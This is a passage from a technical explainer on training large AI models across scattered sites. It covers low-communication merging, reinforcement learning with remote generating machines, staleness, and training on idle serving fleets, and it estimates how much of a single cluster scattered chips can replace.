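Separating the clusters probably didn't make the model better. In the controlled tests by Charles and colleagues, adding learners nearly always raised the loss. IsoLoCo did beat synchronous AdamW by 0.9% with eight learners, but part of that gain came from a better outer step, which also works on a single cluster. Core Automation's gain could likewise have come from a new optimizer or architecture, if the standard run didn't use it too. The best test would be to train the same model with the same optimizer on one cluster. Two learners are also the easiest case for low-communication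 methods, so the result is weak evidence of how well training would work with eight.

The speed of the link is more informative than the 1%. In the running example, each site needs 29 gigabits per second to exchange 4-bit fragments every 24 steps, only slightly more than Core Automation had. Such a link could therefore almost keep up with a model 30 times larger, but it would be much too slow to bring back a site that had dropped out.

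## Can scattered chips help more with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a pretrained model practices on tasks, asks much less of most of its chips than pretraining does. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a run of this kind that Prime Intellect organized over the internet. One step went as follows:

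1. The generating machines took 256 math and programming problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, 4,096 in total.
2. A program marked each attempt right or wrong.
3. The training cluster compared each attempt with the others at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 were right, the average score was 0.25, so a right attempt counted as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25 (before rescaling).
4. The cluster computed gradients that made the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of the others less likely. It took 8 optimizer steps, with 512 attempts in each.
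5. The cluster sent the new weights to the generating machines.

Generating the attempts is ordinary inference and produces no gradients, so the sites that do it have nothing to exchange with one another. The all-reduce stays inside the training cluster that updates the weights.

Generating also takes much less memory than training, because it needs no optimizer data. In the running example, the weights alone fit on 10 chips with 200 gigabytes each, and the text in progress needs some additional memory. A site with 30 idle chips, too few for a DiLoCo learner, could therefore generate attempts.

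Generation accounts for most of the work in reinforcement learning. In INTELLECT-2, it used about 4.5 times as many arithmetic operations as updating, or 82% of the total. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that generation took over 70% of the training time for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters that learned to act in simulated environments. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 87% for Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. At that share, almost seven chips would be generating for every similar chip doing updates.

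### Weights out, attempts back

The attempts are much smaller than the model weights. Even if all 4,096 attempts in an INTELLECT-2 step had reached the 32,000-token limit, they would have totaled 131 million tokens, or about half a gigabyte. Each generating machine had to download 62 gigabytes of weights.

Suppose that one of the eight sites in the running example updates the weights and the other seven generate samples. Sending each of the seven a full copy of the weights at every refresh takes 16,000 gigabits per site at 16 bits per parameter. Sending only the weights that changed takes about 2% as much data in practice.

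| Sent to each generating site | Data | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 16,000 gigabits | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Changed weights only | 320 gigabits | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |

These times assume that the sites pass the data along to one another. If the updating site sent all seven full copies itself over a 100-gigabit link, it would need 19 minutes.

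Even sending a full copy of the weights may be tolerable when steps are long. The generation stage that Jiang and colleagues cite for Kimi K2 took 12,202 seconds, which implies a step of almost four hours. Stopping for 27 minutes would add about 11% to that. The generating sites can also avoid the delay by working with the old weights while the new ones arrive, though some of their output will then come from outdated weights.

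Real transfers can be slower than the link speeds suggest. Jiang and colleagues moved a 2.2-terabyte checkpoint of a synthetic model between two Amazon cloud regions, with each machine limited to 5 gigabits per second. Copying the whole checkpoint took 87.5 minutes, while sending only the changed values took 150 to 300 seconds. The team changed 3% or 5% of the values for this test, more than the 0.6% to 1.2% it had measured in the first steps of training six real models.

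### Why so few weights change

The gradient affects almost every weight, but most of the changes disappear when the chips round to 16 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated how far a weight must move before its stored value changes. The usual 16-bit format keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so the threshold is roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 0.000003, the Adam optimizer moves a weight by about that rate per step, so the stored value would change only after some 13 steps in the same direction.

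Rounding doesn't lose the small updates, because the updating cluster accumulates them in its own 32-bit copy of the weights and sends a weight once its 16-bit value changes. The message contains the new values themselves, so the generating site ends up with exactly the same weights as if it had downloaded all of them.

The saving from sending only the changes doesn't carry over to pretraining, where learning rates are around 0.0001, because a single step at that rate would already change the stored value of a weight of 0.01. Each site also needs the previous version to apply the changes to. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* describes a 1,024-gibibyte checkpoint with average changes of 20.3 gibibytes. The company also sends a full copy periodically, which reduces the saving over 50 steps from 98% to about 94%.

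A generating site that drops out needs only the current weights to rejoin. In the running example, the weights are 16,000 gigabits, compared with the 96,000 gigabits that a returning learner needs.

### INTELLECT-2

Unlike INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2 was open to anyone, including people with consumer GPUs. Contributors only generated outputs, and Prime Intellect updated the model on its own cluster. The run started from QwQ-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the experiments lasted two weeks.

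The cluster cut the full weights of each new version into pieces and uploaded them to relay servers. Contributors could start downloading before the last piece was there. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average, an effective speed of 590 megabits per second.

Since the contributors were strangers, Prime Intellect had to check that they had run the right model. Each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens, which slowed the machine by about 1%. A trusted machine then fed some of the finished attempts through the model and compared fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because a model can read a finished text all at once but has to write it token by token.

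Further checks dealt with other ways to cheat. A formula assigned the problems so that nobody could pick easy ones, and validators rejected attempts that stopped suspiciously early. They also looked for signs that a smaller model had written the text and the large one had only produced the fingerprints. Contributors who failed a check lost their place in the run and paid a penalty.

The copies of the model that generated attempts were about two steps old. In the main run, a full batch of checked attempts was ready about 43 minutes after the broadcast began, or 29 minutes after it ended. The cluster needed about 21 minutes for its part of a step, so a two-step delay almost exactly covered broadcasting, generating and checking, and the cluster spent little time idle.

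The model itself improved only a little:

| Test | QwQ-32B (starting point) | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so gains of this size could easily be noise. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had little left to gain from more of the same training. The run was also meant to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but that mostly failed. The run is good evidence that the logistics work, but it is weak evidence about learning because no copy was trained in one data center for comparison.

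### Larger runs in 2026

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has since used the same division of labor for a model the size of the running example. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, starting from the open model Kimi K2.5. The run used GPUs in three regions, with generating clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, the updating cluster put the changed weights in ordinary cloud storage, where each generating cluster fetched them. Cursor gives the size of each update as "a handful of gigabytes". That is less than the 2% assumed above and would take seconds to send over a 10-gigabit link.

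For a mixture-of-experts model, though, the traffic in the other direction can be larger. Cursor's generating chips also report which sub-networks handled each token in every layer, so that the updating chips can use the same ones. If a model has 60 such layers and picks 8 sub-networks in each, at 2 bytes per choice, that adds about a kilobyte per token, or 126 gigabytes for 131 million tokens. That is still modest for seven sites over a step lasting hours, but it is more than the texts and scores alone.

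Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's programming test, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. Part of that gain came from additional pretraining on code, and Cursor has not published a single-site version of the run. Some of the generation and environment services failed during training without stopping the job. For scattered sites, this tolerance of failures is the most important advantage over a synchronous cluster.

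The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a much smaller experiment, *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with generating machines in up to four regions, over links of 1 to 10 gigabits per second. Sending a full copy of the 8-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit link took 128 seconds, almost three times as long as generating a batch. By sending only the changes to the model, *AuroraRL* got within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single data center.

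### How much does staleness hurt?

In reinforcement learning, staleness is the number of weight updates between the model version that generated an attempt and the update that trains on it. The method assumes that attempts reflect the current model's behavior. Trainers can correct for small differences by comparing the probabilities that the old and new weights assign to each token, but the correction becomes unreliable as the difference between versions grows.

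Delays of a few steps seem to do little harm. Before INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and its scores rose as fast as in a synchronous run. *DORA* (2026) compares attempts that were one step old with fresh ones. The older attempts were longer, with a median of 1,495 tokens against 1,015, because hard problems take longer to finish. At equal difficulty, the two groups scored the same. However, that comparison only covers the quality of the attempts, and a good attempt from an older version of the model could still be less useful for learning.

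A delay of eight steps can be too long. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at Tencent with delays of one and eight steps. With a one-step delay, the test score stayed near 0.30. With eight, it rose to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449, so the longer delay would have looked better in a shorter experiment. A more cautious update rule, which limited the tokens whose probabilities had shifted most, largely fixed the problem. With this rule, the best math score was 34.8 at a delay of eight steps and 35.8 at one.

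*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also found that early learning was slowest with a limit of eight steps, in an 8-billion-parameter model at ByteDance. The team split the delay into the time spent writing an attempt and the time the attempt then waits in a queue. The wait is avoidable, because a long queue just means that the generating chips are producing more than the cluster can use. The team discarded the surplus, starting with the most out-of-date attempts. This matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

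Transfers between scattered sites add much delay only if they take a large part of a step. With four-hour steps, even the 27-minute full copy adds less than one step. If a step took 20 minutes, as in INTELLECT-2, the same copy would always arrive more than a step late, and sending only the changes would be worthwhile.

### Long tasks, the updating cluster and pretraining

A faster link doesn't shorten the time a model takes to generate an attempt. If an agent works on a programming task for three hours while the cluster updates the weights every 20 minutes, the weights that produced the start of the attempt are nine updates old when it finishes. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because the steps in each attempt have to happen in order. Gao and colleagues found that three-quarters of the attempts in a batch finished within the first 30% of the generation time, and the slow ones took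 up the rest.

The cluster can wait for late attempts, which leaves chips idle, or discard them. *Motif 3* (2026) discards any attempt more than one step old. Discarding wastes the work, and Li and colleagues warn that it can tilt training toward short, easy problems. *Motif 3* also replaces the weights while attempts are in progress, so the later tokens come from a newer version.

Updating the weights is still an ordinary training job with an all-reduce at every step. *RLBoost* (2025) moves generation to cheap GPUs that the cloud provider can take back at any time, but keeps the weight updates on a reserved cluster because every interruption to them would force a restart. If a 100,000-chip run uses 87% of its compute for generation, the other 13,000 chips still have to be in one place or have fast fiber between them.

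Low-communication methods might relax this constraint too. Miahi and Belilovsky tested DiLoCo-style merging for the part of training that updates the model, with eight steps between merges, and sent only the changes large enough to show up after rounding. On a math benchmark with four models, the results matched ordinary DiLoCo, and the largest test used a seventeenth of its traffic. They believe this is the first demonstration that DiLoCo works for reinforcement learning of language models. Nobody has shown it working near a trillion parameters.

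How much scattered chips help also depends on how a company divides its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes half of the total and generation is 80% of that, scattered chips can do 40% of all the work. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth, they can do 8%, and the other 92% is pretraining and updating. INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 are favorable cases in this respect because both started from a model that another developer had pretrained.

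## Can a serving fleet do training work in its idle hours?

Serving chips can generate attempts for reinforcement learning because that is inference, the work they already do. Pretraining is harder because a serving site has to act as a learner for a few hours to join a low-communication run. The site needs memory for a full training copy of the model, fast internal links, chips that can train, and a way to leave the run within seconds when users return.

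### The smallest useful learner

A learner in the running example needs at least 60 chips with 200 gigabytes each, or up to 100 if Avesani and colleagues' estimate of the total memory is right. One serving copy of the same model needs little more than 10 chips, so a site has to free the chips of roughly six to ten copies at once to run one learner.

A learner with enough memory to hold the model can still be too slow to be useful. Suppose a learner has 100 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second. At six operations per parameter per token, a dense trillion-parameter model requires 6 × 10¹² operations per token, so the learner processes about 17,000 tokens per second. In 100 days without interruption, it would process 144 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the ten trillion tokens.

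A mixture-of-experts model suits idle hours much better than a dense one, because the learner stores every sub-network but runs only a few per token. If 32 billion of the trillion parameters are active, as in Cursor's Composer 2, the same chips could process about 520,000 tokens per second, or 45% of the ten trillion tokens in 100 days. Communication inside the learner would lower both figures. The smallest learner that can hold the model is therefore fast enough to be useful, whereas a dense model would need thousands of idle chips in one place.

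The links inside the site are less of a problem. Serving a large model already requires tensor parallelism across a small group of chips, and a learner can use pipeline parallelism between groups. With 20,000 numbers per token at 16 bits each, every boundary between groups carries about 5 gigabits per second in each direction for the dense model and 170 for the mixture of experts. A single 400-gigabit network port could handle either.

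Modal, a company that runs customers' code on GPUs from many cloud providers, tried to train on its own idle chips. Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin warn in *Recycling the World Computer* that such chips may be in different regions and that a job can't count on the specialized fast links of a training cluster. They also estimate the fleet's idle time, which the last column below converts into the number of GPUs that would be idle around the clock.

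| Memory per GPU, at least | Idle GPU-hours per month | Equivalent number of idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 gigabytes | 1.2 million | 1,640 |
| 40 gigabytes | 500,000 | 680 |
| 80 gigabytes | 300,000 | 410 |
| 141 gigabytes | 100,000 | 140 |

Only a twelfth of the idle time is on the largest chips. Those 140 GPUs aren't all in one building, and even if they were, their combined memory of about 19 terabytes would be just enough for one learner of the running example.

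Fleets also differ in whether their chips suit training. Operators usually buy different GPUs for training and inference, according to *Aryl* (2022), an early proposal to lend inference servers to training jobs. DeepSeek is an exception. According to its overview of its serving system, which Atlas Cloud reposted, it runs inference on all nodes during the day and moves some to research and training each night. Google's mixed-chip runs show that learners can use different chips, though each still needs enough memory.

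### How long do the chips stay idle?

Average idle time overstates what training can use, because a learner needs several minutes to load. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, from a replay of a week of requests to 223 mostly little-used models on 1,100 GPUs at Ant Group. In the replay, a model goes to sleep after a set time without requests and wakes at the next one. The last column is the product of two of the paper's figures and shows the share of all GPU time that falls in long idle stretches.

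| Wait before lending | GPU time available | Interruptions per GPU per day | Part of it in stretches of an hour or more | Long stretches as a share of all GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 54% | 28% |
| 1 minute | 47.8% | 99 | 59% | 28% |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 74% | 27% |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 90% | 24% |

With a one-minute wait, the median idle stretch lasts 62 seconds, which is too short for a trillion-parameter learner to finish loading. Waiting half an hour gives up very little usable training time and cuts interruptions from 99 per day to about 3.

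These figures ignore the delay for users whose request wakes a sleeping model. With limits on that delay and a one-minute wait, Shi and colleagues put the lendable share at 38%. If the model has to load from disk, waking takes four minutes and the share drops below 8%, even with the best waiting time for each service. Their system keeps the sleeping model in the host computers' memory, so it frees the GPUs in about a second and wakes the model in three or four seconds. The borrowers in their system are other inference jobs, so nobody has tested this handover with training.

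A learner also needs all its chips at the same time. The replay assumes that each service can lend its GPUs separately, but most of these services had at most ten GPUs when the team selected them. A 100-GPU learner would need at least ten such services to be asleep together. If each slept 48% of the time independently of the others, all ten would be asleep only 0.06% of the time. At least 276 GPUs were free in 95% of all minutes, but they were not always the same ones, so a learner would have to move from chip to chip to use them.

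Larger blocks of idle chips are more promising. Ant Group kept about 3,000 more GPUs assigned to models with no user traffic, ready for tests and for rolling back to older versions. Big services also have predictable quiet hours. In the inference cluster described in *Aryl*, traffic peaked for about four hours at night and was lowest before dawn.

Training on spare serving GPUs already works for smaller jobs. *EasyScale* (2022) reports on a cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs in which training jobs used an average of 459 temporarily idle ones. The jobs returned GPUs to serving within seconds and filled newly idle ones within five minutes. Those jobs could run on more or fewer GPUs as availability changed, but a learner that barely fits in memory has to stop when it loses a few chips.

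### Google's scavenging experiment

Google uses the term "scavenging" for adding temporarily idle accelerators to a training run and releasing them when they are needed elsewhere. Douillard presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way of "turning stranded resources into useful capacity."

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated a day-night cycle while training a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens. Four learners trained throughout, and 1, 2, 4 or 12 more were present for half of the run's total computation, raising the available compute by 25% to 300% while they were there. Every run did the same total amount of computation.

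Half of the work runs at normal speed and the other half runs 1 + s times as fast, where s is the extra share of compute. The ideal training time is therefore 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + s) of the original.

| Extra compute | Learners at the peak | Ideal time | Time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Time, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
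| 100% | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 16 | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo matches the ideal in every row, so joining, leaving and merging added no visible delay. Measured wall-clock times would probably include a small delay somewhere. The paper describes the day-night cycle and the synchronous comparison as simulated, and it never states that the learners were timed. The times probably come from counting steps, in which case they confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real delays.

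The synchronous column includes two overheads the team identified: sending the current model to new chips, and running the all-reduce over distant links with no reserved bandwidth. These overheads made the half of the work done with extra chips take 1.4 to 2.4 times as long as it ideally would, and synchronous training saved time only with 300% extra compute. A company with reserved fiber between its sites would lose much less time.

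The model quality results are more reliable, because the team actually trained these models. Average text scores with Decoupled DiLoCo stayed between 60.6 and 61.3, and vision scores between 45.2 and 47.2, with no trend as learners were added. Validation loss changed by at most 0.09% with up to 8 learners and rose by 0.23% with 16. Based on the scaling curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to synchronous training, making up that 0.23% would take about 5% more compute.

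In a second set of runs, the team fixed the number of steps, so the extra learners added tokens. Doubling the compute for half of the steps lowered the loss by 0.78% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 0.79% with synchronous training. Quadrupling it lowered the loss by 1.30% and 1.41%, respectively. At least for this small model, tokens from temporary learners lowered the loss nearly as much as tokens from a single synchronous job.

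The extra learners were present for half of the work but less than half of the time. With 300% extra compute, they were there for 20% of the running time, or about five hours a day. With 100% extra, they were there for a third of it, or eight hours a day. The second case fits the running example if four of the eight sites always train and the other four serve users by day and train for eight hours a night. The run would then take 75% of the time that the four permanent sites would need alone.

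### Joining every night and leaving every morning

The Google experiment uses a model so small that catching up a new learner is cheap. The learner needs the weights and both running averages, or about 192 gigabits for 2 billion parameters. A 5-gigabit link sends that in 38 seconds. In the running example it is 96,000 gigabits:

| Bandwidth for the joining site | Time to copy the model | Share of an eight-hour night |
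|---|---|---|
| 29 gigabits per second | 55 minutes | 11% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 16 minutes | 3% |
| 400 gigabits per second | 4 minutes | 1% |

Losing 3% of the night would be acceptable, but the copy also has to arrive within one sync interval, which is four minutes here, so only the 400-gigabit link is fast enough. With a 100-gigabit link, the interval would have to be about 96 steps, giving the learners more time to drift apart. The time it takes to join is the main reason short idle stretches are useless for a large model.

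The same problem is harder in synchronous training, because all the existing chips have to stop while the new one receives the current model.

Leaving is easier. The site can kill its training job, and the other learners carry on. The run loses the learner's updates to each fragment since that fragment's last merge, on average about 12 steps, or two minutes of work. Modal must be able to kill background jobs within tens to hundreds of milliseconds on the GPUs it keeps in reserve for sudden demand. A training job that has nothing to save before it stops could meet that limit.

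Users then wait for the serving model to resume. In a four-hour test by Shi and colleagues, in which another inference job borrowed the chips, the median wait for the first token was under 0.2 seconds. But about 12% of requests waited more than two seconds, and the slowest 1% waited ten seconds or more. A company could avoid most of this delay by keeping some serving copies running all night and lending only the surplus chips. It would also have to take chips back before demand rises in the morning, because a learner at its minimum size stops entirely when it loses any group of chips.

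### Training beside live requests

Chips that are serving users also have spare capacity. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) includes a 20-minute sample from a coding assistant run by the software company Nutanix, in which the average load was about 60% of what the hardware could handle. DeltaServe uses the spare capacity for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so serving and fine-tuning can share one copy of the weights. The forward pass of fine-tuning is nearly the same computation as processing a user's prompt, so both can run in the same batch. The backward pass runs as a separate process that yields to new requests after each layer.

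On the Nutanix trace, sharing GPUs between serving and fine-tuning met every latency target and did 39% more fine-tuning than a setup with a separate GPU for it. Pretraining can't share a model copy with users because it changes every weight at every step, and users need a stable model. It also needs memory for every parameter's gradients and optimizer data, and a chip that still holds a serving model and its users' text has little left. A DiLoCo learner can therefore use only chips that are entirely free, which rules out most of the 40% gap in Nutanix's load.

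Training on free chips can still slow down serving on neighboring ones, since they may share host computers, network links and storage. Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) studied this at Maincode, an Australian AI company, in *Not Every Sync Is Safe*. In their setup, each DiLoCo merge takes about eight seconds and may delay any request in progress. Their scheduler, WA-DiLoCo, tries to time merges for quiet moments. It allows a merge between 128 and 512 steps after the last one, weighing the learners' progress against the serving load.

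The team compared the scheduler with merges at random times, using the same number of merges for both. That is a better test than the usual comparison with a fixed interval, because it separates the timing of the merges from their number. Under a steady load that was sensitive to merges, these shares of requests missed their latency target:

| Timing of merges | Late requests |
|---|---|
| Every 256 steps | 19.2% |
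| Every 512 steps | 11.0% |
| Postponed while the serving system is busy | 13.7% |
| WA-DiLoCo | 6.5% |
| Random, as many merges as WA-DiLoCo | 6.4% |

WA-DiLoCo and random timing both easily beat the fixed intervals, so WA-DiLoCo's advantage did not come from recognizing good moments to merge. When requests came in bursts, it did slightly worse than random timing. A version that counted the requests likely to overlap each merge did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance.

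The one practical scheduler that clearly beat random timing also forecasts demand. It keeps a running average of recent request rates, estimates how many requests would overlap a merge at each permitted time, and picks the time with the fewest. The share of late requests fell from 6.54% to 5.09%, or about 60 fewer out of 4,300 in ten minutes, and it improved in 8 of 10 trials.

This small test supports only the conclusion that timing can matter when merges disturb serving and demand is partly predictable. All ten trials used the same request pattern and the same small serving model, with eight merges each. The experiment ran on one eight-GPU machine, and its training model had 135 million parameters, 7,400 times fewer than the running example. The serving software was real, but the team replayed recorded merges beside it instead of training live alongside customer traffic. The team also had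 no properly matched run without merges for this request pattern, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 5.09% was due to merging.

The eight-second merge time may not carry over either. In a separate test, the team averaged a gibibyte per GPU across 16 to 48 GPUs in about 6 milliseconds, so moving the data can't explain such a long merge for such a small model. On all six ordinary serving setups the team tried, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, neither training pressure nor merges changed the slowest 5% of response times by more than 0.5%.

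For a trillion-parameter model, a plain DiLoCo merge over a 100-gigabit link takes 280 seconds, longer than most daytime lulls. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids long merges by sending a fragment at every step, but two fragments are always in transit, so the transfers can't be timed to fall in lulls. Nobody has measured whether this constant 29 gigabits per second of traffic would affect the users of a serving site.

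### Other work for the same hours

Modal's attempt is the closest thing to a real test of DiLoCo on a serving fleet, and it did not go well. Cowen and colleagues had trouble with the fault-tolerance software and an "explosion of egress costs", the fees that cloud providers charge for data leaving their networks. In the running example, each site sends 29 gigabits per second, or 315 terabytes per day. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, that would cost about $16,000 a day, or more than $6 per chip-hour for a 100-chip learner. Companies with their own fiber, such as Google and Meta, don't pay such fees, so this part of Modal's experience mostly doesn't apply to them.

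Modal went back to using its idle GPUs for inference and evolutionary algorithms, which need little or no communication between machines. *Valve* (2026) describes a system that runs non-urgent inference on the same GPUs as live requests. On a production cluster of 8,054 GPUs, it raised average utilization by 34.6%, which saved the equivalent of 2,170 GPUs. A company that has a backlog of non-urgent inference, or needs to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, can do this work on ten free chips for a few minutes at a time.

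## How much of a single cluster can scattered capacity replace?

The losses measured so far combine into one estimate of what a set of scattered chips is worth:

effective chips = number of chips × share of the day they are free × compute utilization × goodput × statistical efficiency × hardware factor

The hardware factor is the average speed of the scattered chips divided by the speed of the chips in the cluster they would replace. If half the scattered chips are as fast as the cluster's and the other half run at half that speed, the factor is 75%.

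Suppose each of the 8 sites in the running example has 1,000 chips, and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. If no time is lost, the chips can train a dense trillion-parameter model on 13 million tokens in a 10-second step and on ten trillion tokens in 87 days. Single clusters also lose time. Gemini 2.5 had 93% goodput, and its reported losses had nothing to do with distance. At that goodput, 8,000 chips in one place do the work of about 7,440 ideal ones and need 93 days.

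### Three cases

In the first case, private fiber joins the sites and they train synchronously. The best test of utilization over a long distance is Nvidia's run, which trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. According to AIgazine's *Decentralized AI Training*, the run kept over 96% of its normal throughput. That figure is secondhand but plausible, since one fiber pair per site would give the running example 90% if the chips waited for every exchange and 99% if they didn't.

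In the second case, 8 sites work as full-time learners, connected by ordinary links of about 100 gigabits per second, and merge with Decoupled DiLoCo. Google's 12-billion-parameter run across the United States kept about the same step time as a run in one data center. There is no real run near a trillion parameters, but Charles and colleagues simulated DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, at 20 seconds per step. Reaching 95% utilization took 687 gigabits per second with synchronous training and 72 with plain DiLoCo merging every 100 steps. Sending fragments and 4-bit values would reduce the 72 further, so the links are unlikely to be the bottleneck.

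In the third case, the same 8,000 chips serve users and are free for eight hours every night, at the same time at all sites. Starting and stopping training takes 15 minutes a night. The chips were bought for serving, so we assume they train 70% as fast as the newest training chips.

| Factor | Private fiber | 8 full-time learners | Serving fleet at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the day free | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 33% (assumed) |
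| Compute utilization | 96% (measured, two sites) | 100% (measured, 12 billion parameters) | 97% (assumed) |
| Goodput | 93% (measured, Gemini 2.5) | 98% (simulated, 150,000 chips) | 98% (simulated, 150,000 chips) |
| Statistical efficiency | 100% (same computation) | 80% (measured at 2.4 billion parameters, assumed at a trillion) | 80% (same) |
| Hardware factor | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
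| Effective chips, out of 8,000 | 7,140 | 6,270 | 1,420 |
| Compared with the single cluster | 96% | 84% | 19% |
| Days for the same work | 97 | 111 | 489 |

Sites linked by private fiber can replace a single cluster almost completely, and this case has the most measured inputs. The remaining uncertainty is more about money and building permits than about training.

For the full-time learners, statistical efficiency affects the result more than all other factors combined. Epoch AI's estimate of 67% for eight learners would lower the result from 84% to 71% of the cluster. Google's more recent text scores suggest an efficiency close to 100%, at which the learners would match the cluster or slightly beat it. They could beat it because their goodput comes from a simulation, which leaves out the debugging and rollbacks included in the cluster's real run. With 93% goodput for both, the middle estimate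 is 80%.

For the serving fleet, by far the largest loss comes from the chips being free for only part of the day. Perfect merging would raise the result from 19% to only 24%, and chips as fast as the cluster's would raise it to 27%, but chips that were free all day would raise it to 57%. Eight hours a night is also a fairly generous assumption. In the Ant Group replay, long idle stretches made up about a quarter of all GPU time, and the training jobs in *EasyScale* used an average of 15% of the cluster's GPUs.

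A company would need about 42,000 of these part-time chips to replace the 8,000-chip cluster. That isn't unreasonable for a company that already owns the chips to serve its users, but whether it is worthwhile depends on what else the chips could do at night.

If the sites in the third case were spread around the world so that their nights didn't coincide, the result would rise to about 23%, and the run would never have to stop. Two or three learners would be training at a time, and Charles and colleagues found almost no loss with so few. But every site would have to copy the current model from another site each evening, which takes a 400-gigabit link, instead of reloading its own copy from the night before.

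### Much larger clusters

Hardware failures are too rare at 8,000 chips to affect the comparison much, but at hundreds of thousands of chips they determine its outcome. The next table shows effective chips as a share of all chips. It replaces the measured goodput with simulated figures from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, in which each chip fails about once a year, and keeps the other inputs the same.

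| Total chips | Synchronous over private fiber | 8 learners, 80% statistical efficiency | 8 learners, 67% statistical efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 84% | 78% | 65% |
| 300,000 | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| 600,000 | 66% | 75% | 63% |
| 1.2 million | 56% | 70% | 59% |
| 2.4 million | 38% | 64% | 53% |

The two methods break even at about 300,000 chips if the learners' efficiency is 80%, and at somewhat more than 600,000 if it is 67%. Meta's GPUs failed about a third as often as the simulated chips, which would move the first break-even point to roughly a million chips. These estimates are rough because the efficiencies come from models hundreds of times smaller than anything a company would train on a million chips.

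Beyond the break-even point, a company with a million chips on one campus could also divide them into 8 learners for the same reason. The campus would then have the same statistical loss as the scattered sites, so almost the only remaining disadvantage of scattering would be lower bandwidth.

### What does not scale

The formula suggests that a company can make up for any loss by adding chips. This works only within limits.

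More learners help if they bring more chips, but splitting a fixed number of chips among more learners only does harm. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 times the compute for eight learners implies that each doubling costs another 14%. Applied to the running example, it gives the following, not counting the other losses:

| Learners | Statistical efficiency | Effective chips, 8,000 in total | Effective chips, 1,000 per learner |
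|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 67% | 5,330 | 5,330 |
| 16 | 58% | 4,660 | 9,320 |
| 64 | 44% | 3,560 | 28,400 |
| 128 | 39% | 3,110 | 49,700 |

By this rule, doubling the number of sites makes the whole about 1.75 times as powerful, a worthwhile gain. But the rule is extrapolated from at most eight learners. In the 512-million-parameter tests by Horoi and colleagues, the loss gap at 64 learners converts to an efficiency of 17% with ordinary DiLoCo and 52% with their improved merging method. Larger models usually lose less, so efficiency at a trillion parameters could be higher than either figure. With dozens of sites, the merging method is still likely to matter a great deal.

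The formula includes chips at small sites even when those sites can't contribute. A hundred sites with 50 free chips each have 5,000 chips in total, but none can host a learner of 60 to 100 chips, so they add nothing to pretraining unless pipeline parallelism over slow links turns out to work at this size. Sites just above the minimum can join, but splitting the same number of chips among more learners lowers efficiency. Reaching 8,000 chips with 100-chip sites takes 80 learners, which have an efficiency of about 43% under the rule above, compared with 67% for 8 learners of 1,000 chips.

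Calendar time is the third limit, and adding chips helps with it least because training steps have to run one after another. The running example needs 750,000 steps of 13 million tokens each. A site that is free for eight hours a night has time for 2,880 steps of 10 seconds, so training would take 260 nights even with perfect chips and perfect merging.

Adding chips does not add training hours to each night. Extra chips can shorten the steps, which raises the bandwidth the sites need, or process more tokens per step. Epoch AI uses a rule that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. Its figure of 1.1 billion tokens for a 2,000-trillion-token run implies a limit of about 78 million for a ten-trillion-token run. With batches of that size and nearly six times as many chips, the run would still take 45 nights, while a dedicated cluster of the same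 size would need 15 days.

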